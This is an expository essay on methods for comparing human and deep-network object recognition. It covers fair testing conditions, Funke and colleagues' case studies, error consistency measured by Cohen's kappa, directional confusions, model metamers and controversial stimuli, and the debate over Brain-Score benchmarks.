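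A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the mental ability for language.

Firestone wants researchers to take the same care with networks, and describes three ways to do so. One is to give the network human limits. His example is adversarial images, which are altered to make a network misclassify them. People often can't see the changes, and many researchers took this as a sign that networks process pictures very differently. But a network receives the exact value of every pixel, whereas a person looks at a screen through an imperfect eye, and some of the changes are too small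 to appear on an ordinary screen. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that would still fool them. The changes that made the networks label a cat "dog" also made it look dog-like to people, who called it a dog when they saw it briefly. Firestone accepts that this will not explain every adversarial image that fools only networks.

Researchers can also test people under the same limits as the network. Networks confidently assign labels such as "crossword puzzle" to some patterns that look meaningless to people. A person could call such a pattern "some striped bars", but an ImageNet classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 labels. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone had people choose from a few of those labels too, and the participants agreed with the network more often than chance. This agreement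 is easy to overrate, because a person can think "crossword puzzle" fits better than "bagel" without seeing a crossword. The amount of agreement also depends heavily on the choice of pictures and labels, as Funke and colleagues note, citing *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*.

Firestone's remaining method is to adapt the task to each participant, just as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money. He counts as an example the experiment in which networks acquired a shape bias by training on repainted photographs. In his view, the networks could always have classified by shape, but their earlier training never required it. This stretches the idea of competence, because the retrained network has different weights from the original. The experiment shows that the architecture can learn to use shape, but it cannot show that the original network already had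 the ability and failed to use it.

The distinction could also excuse any failure, since a defender can always suggest a hidden obstacle. Firestone avoids this by asking researchers either to remove the obstacle and test again, or to argue that it makes no relevant difference. He used same–different judgements as an example of a failure that such obstacles do not explain. Adding human limits would not help the networks, people and networks had the same two labels to choose from, and even ducklings can do similar tasks. But it is hard to rule out every obstacle. Firestone was considering small networks trained from random weights, and larger pretrained networks have since learned the task. Some have applied it to new styles of drawing. Firestone had allowed for this, writing that another test might still reveal the ability.

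### Five checks and three case studies

Funke and colleagues offer a checklist for comparing people and machines:

- Isolate the property of interest, because people and networks differ in many ways at once.
- Make the experimental conditions as similar as possible.
- Distinguish a mechanism that is enough for a task from one that the task requires.
- Test whether a mechanism also matters in other tasks and with other pictures.
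- Resist the tendency to interpret everything from a human point of view.

Their three case studies show what can go wrong.

#### Closed contours

Each picture in this study contained a line of three to nine straight segments, and the task was to tell whether the line closed into a loop or stayed open. Shorter open lines around it made the task harder. People are thought to solve such tasks by joining the segments across the whole picture. They were right 88.4 per cent of the time, and a ResNet-50 with further training on the task was right 99.95 per cent of the time. The network's high accuracy does not by itself show that it had also learned to follow the whole line.

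Funke and colleagues then tested the network on 15 new versions of the pictures without further training. It did well when the main line had more segments or when the surrounding lines were missing. But its accuracy fell to about chance when the lines had a different colour or width. People still scored 90.5 per cent when the lines were white instead of black.

Next, the researchers trained a BagNet, whose windows of 33 by 33 pixels are too small to cover the whole line. It was still right almost 90 per cent of the time, because the images contained an unintended clue. The surrounding lines had only long segments, whereas the main line could have short ones, so a short segment with a loose end meant that the main line was open.

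The ResNet-50 probably did not depend heavily on the short segments, because it still did well when the surrounding lines also had them, while the BagNet failed. The BagNet's success on the original images shows that the task does not require the method people are thought to use, but it does not show which method the ResNet-50 used.

#### Feedback in visual reasoning

Kim, Ricci and Serre concluded from same–different experiments with small networks that feedback processes in the brain, such as attention and working memory, are probably important for abstract visual reasoning. Funke and colleagues responded by testing ResNet-50, a larger network without feedback. After pretraining on ImageNet and further training on 28,000 pictures, it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems of the synthetic visual reasoning test. The test therefore does not require feedback, even if feedback helped the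 smaller networks.

When trained on only 1,000 pictures, the ResNet-50 did worse on same–different problems than on spatial ones. This is weak evidence that the network differs from people, because human participants already have a lifetime of visual experience. A human visual system without that experience might also find sameness harder to learn than spatial relations.

Feedback is also hard to isolate as a cause, because a network with loops that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a longer feed-forward network with one copy of its layers for each step. Funke and colleagues were right to limit their conclusion to this set of problems. Puebla and Bowers later found that a similarly trained ResNet-50 often failed on new kinds of drawing.

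#### Recognition from small crops

In 2016, Ullman and colleagues repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until most people could no longer recognise the object. Recognition collapsed suddenly at a certain point. Their measure of this drop was

recognition gap = share of people who recognise the smallest recognisable crop − share who recognise the largest unrecognisable crop.

Ullman and colleagues measured the gap in recognition rates between an image crop and a slightly smaller one. If 90 per cent of people recognise the first and 20 per cent recognise the second, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for computer programs given the same crops. The researchers concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the programs lacked.

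But the crops came from a search for the point where human recognition breaks down, and there is no reason to expect a program's recognition to break down at the same point. Funke and colleagues ran a new search with a BagNet, choosing at each step the crop that the network classified best and stopping when its probability for the correct label fell below 0.5. On these crops, the network's average gap was 0.99. An earlier study had found the reverse of Ullman's result, with a small gap in people on crops selected for a network.

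The network's gap of 0.99 is a difference in the probability it gives to the correct label, whereas the human gap of 0.71 is a difference in the share of people who succeed, so the two figures don't show that the network is more sensitive than people. But there is no longer evidence that only people have a sharp drop. The network and people still needed different crops, so they probably use different features.

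### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

Two systems can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compare mistakes picture by picture, using a measure they call error consistency. It first counts how often two observers are both right or both wrong. But two accurate observers will agree on many pictures by chance. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, then

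expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two observers each classify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they are both right on 72 pictures and both wrong on 12, the observed agreement is 0.84, and κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

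Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to data from the cue-conflict experiment. They also tested CORnet-S, which has loops and whose activations matched brain recordings unusually well. The table gives the average kappa on cue-conflict images.

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

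The networks agreed with one another much more than people agreed with one another, but they barely agreed with people. CORnet-S made nearly the same mistakes as a standard ResNet-50, even though it has loops and matches brain recordings well. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made mistakes more like people's on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict images or line drawings.

Geirhos and colleagues regard consistent errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. Different methods can give the same results, as when two sorting programs work differently but always produce the same list. Systems that share a strategy can also differ in some of their errors, because random variation causes mistakes too. People presumably recognise objects in broadly similar ways, yet the kappa for consistency between their errors was only 0.331, so that value is a more realistic target for a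 network than 1.

Kappa also doesn't fully remove the influence of accuracy. On silhouettes, people were right 75 per cent of the time on average and the networks 54 per cent. At those accuracies, the expected agreement is 0.52. The observed agreement cannot exceed 0.79, because people must be right and the network wrong on at least 21 per cent of all the pictures. Kappa can therefore be at most (0.79 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.56, even if the network is right only on pictures that people also get right. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes at least part of the low agreement between people and networks to differences in accuracy.

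Newer networks have narrowed the gap on some measures. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, recent vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on captioned images, equalled or exceeded human accuracy. They also matched the response patterns of people as a group more closely than older convolutional networks did.

### The direction of mistakes

Kappa does not depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examines the wrong answers, and in particular whether observers mistake one category for another more often than the reverse. If an observer labels 10 per cent of bear images as dogs and 2 per cent of dog images as bears, the asymmetry for that pair is 0.08.

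The researchers used about 83,000 human answers to photographs distorted in 12 ways, such as with noise or low contrast. The photographs came from 16 categories, which form 120 pairs. "Breadth" is the share of these pairs with any asymmetry, and "strength" is the average asymmetry among the asymmetric pairs.

| | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks together | 0.535 | 0.141 |
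| Networks trained on one distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on mixed noise | 0.583 | 0.025 |

People had slight asymmetries in many pairs. The networks had fewer but much stronger ones, because they gave a few wrong answers repeatedly. These answers depended on the type of distortion. The standard networks were about as accurate as people on these pictures, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

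Training on distorted pictures made the networks' overall asymmetry similar to that of people, but the networks had weak asymmetries in relatively few pairs, whereas people had them in many. A researcher with only the overall score would have reported a match. The same happened with the newer networks that rank as most human-like on error consistency. When Caglar and colleagues pooled the data across levels of distortion, these networks had a breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people.

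The result for strength is more reliable than the result for breadth. Breadth tends to rise with the number of trials because any difference above zero counts towards it, and Caglar and colleagues found that this explained the lower breadth of individual participants. Every individual participant had a strength between 0.024 and 0.043, compared with 0.121 to 0.154 for the standard networks.

### Pictures designed to separate the explanations

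If ordinary photographs cannot distinguish two systems, researchers can use a program to search for pictures that do. Jenelle Feather and colleagues did this in 2023 with "model metamers". The name comes from colour science, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same. A model metamer is a picture that differs from a natural one but produces the same activations in a chosen layer of a network. To make one, a program starts with noise and adjusts the pixels until the activations match.

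A metamer is made to match the original picture's activations at a chosen layer, so from that layer on a feed-forward network performs the same calculations for both pictures and gives them the same label. If the network ignored the same differences as people, people should also recognise the object in the metamer. But they often could not recognise anything in metamers from late layers. Changes to the training made the metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the problem.

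Other networks also had difficulty with many of these metamers, and the ones they recognised tended to be those that people recognised too. Part of what each network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network, and recognising objects doesn't seem to require ignoring it. However, the test finds only differences that matter to people and not to the network, so it misses any that matter only to the network.

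In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte compared several networks as models of human vision using "controversial stimuli", pictures that a program adjusts until two networks confidently give them different labels. If one network labels a picture "3" and the other labels it "7", at most one can be right about what people will see. Funke and colleagues cite this work as an example of how pictures unlike the training data can show which network shares people's tendencies.

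The experiment used handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. People judged how likely it was that each picture showed each category, and the researchers checked which networks predicted these judgements best. Networks that had learned what pictures of a category look like, and could therefore estimate how typical a picture was, did better than networks that had learned only to assign labels. None fully explained the human judgements. The method can show that one network matches human judgements better than another, but even the best network may work quite differently from people.

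### The critique of benchmarks and the replies

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* quotes a claim that deep convolutional networks are "the best class of candidate models" of a major visual pathway in primates. In 2022, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues disputed such claims. Supporters of these claims pointed out that networks classify photographs more accurately than other models and best predict human errors and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues raised the same objection as Biscione and colleagues to unmanipulated pictures, and called instead for controlled experiments that test hypotheses. They also argued that networks explained almost none of the findings from psychological experiments on vision.

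Golan, Kriegeskorte and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, rather than a single hypothesis. A particular architecture with particular training is one hypothesis about vision, and its failure does not count against all the others. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects every network because VGG-16 failed a test, but it also means that the success of one network is no evidence for networks in general.

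James DiCarlo and colleagues, who develop the Brain-Score benchmark, complained that the critics offered no alternative. A theory in words may explain one illusion, but unlike a network, it cannot predict the response to an arbitrary photograph. They also argued that researchers can turn psychological experiments into benchmarks and test every new model on them. That would answer much of the objection if the benchmark keeps the comparison between conditions. If it averages all the results into one score, a network could make up for failing the critical comparison by doing well on easy pictures.

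Bowers and colleagues question what a high Brain-Score means, but Firestone's criticism concerns low scores. He points out that a small child would almost certainly get a low score for behaviour, despite having a human brain.

The claim that networks explain almost none of the psychological findings was based largely on tests of older networks. Some newer ones do well on visual anagrams and the two-dot grouping task. These successes came from the kind of controlled experiments that Bowers and colleagues were asking for, so they do not weaken the objection to testing with uncontrolled pictures.

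### When several explanations fit equally well

Even a network trained to predict human judgements may not reveal how people make them. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used 1,367 computer-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for authenticity, or how real they looked. The researchers trained a decoder on each of six pretrained networks to predict the ratings.

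The same people also rated the pictures' quality. Their authenticity and quality ratings correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by measuring quality. The last column of the table shows how well each network predicted authenticity after the researchers controlled for quality.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | After removing quality |
|---|---|---|
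| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The VGG networks predicted the ratings better than EfficientNetB3 did, but apparently only through quality. The best networks reached almost 80 per cent of the noise ceiling of 0.82, which would normally count as a good result.

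Re Depaolini and Hasson then made maps of the parts of each picture that most influenced each prediction. Different training runs of the decoder on the same network gave similar maps. Maps from different networks were only moderately similar by one method and hardly similar at all by two others, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. The ratings therefore cannot determine which map, if any, shows what people were looking at, a problem the researchers call non-identifiability.

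Some of the disagreement may come from the maps. One method masks small patches around every pixel, producing detailed maps that are unlikely to correlate strongly. Another fits a simple model to the network's responses, but the fit was only moderate. Only the decoder changed between training runs, so their agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Still, researchers who use such a map as evidence about people have to show that it is more than a product of the chosen network and method. Even if interventions settle what a particular network uses, people may use something else.

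### Human-likeness as a standard

Someone who only wants to understand a network has no reason to treat a match with people as a success or a mismatch as a failure. The BagNet's reliance on loose ends was a good solution to the contour task as the researchers had set it. Knowing about this reliance was useful because it predicted which new pictures the network would get wrong.

Comparing networks with humans can even make the networks harder to understand. Funke and colleagues mention the vehicles imagined by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, which follow very simple rules but seem to an observer to feel fear, aggression or love. The ResNet-50's near-perfect score on closed contours could likewise lead people to assume that it solves the task as humans do. A description in human terms, such as "it follows the line", is only a hypothesis about the network, and changing the line's colour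 was enough to cast doubt on this one.

Researchers also often score other systems against an inflated idea of human ability, a habit that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against and calls "anthropofabulation". In the closed-contour experiment, human participants made mistakes on more than a tenth of the pictures, so a researcher who assumed that people were perfect would have expected too few mistakes from a human-like network.

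*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* recommends studying the differences between networks and human vision instead of looking for similarities, much as biologists compare species. According to the paper, it is unclear how well networks model human vision, partly because many mismatches could be due to unfair tests.

Some of the measures are useful without any human data. Engineers often combine the answers of several networks, hoping that one will be right where another is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues found a kappa of 0.793 between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, although one has 121 layers and the other 18. Combining two networks that make so many of the same mistakes would help less than their different designs suggest.
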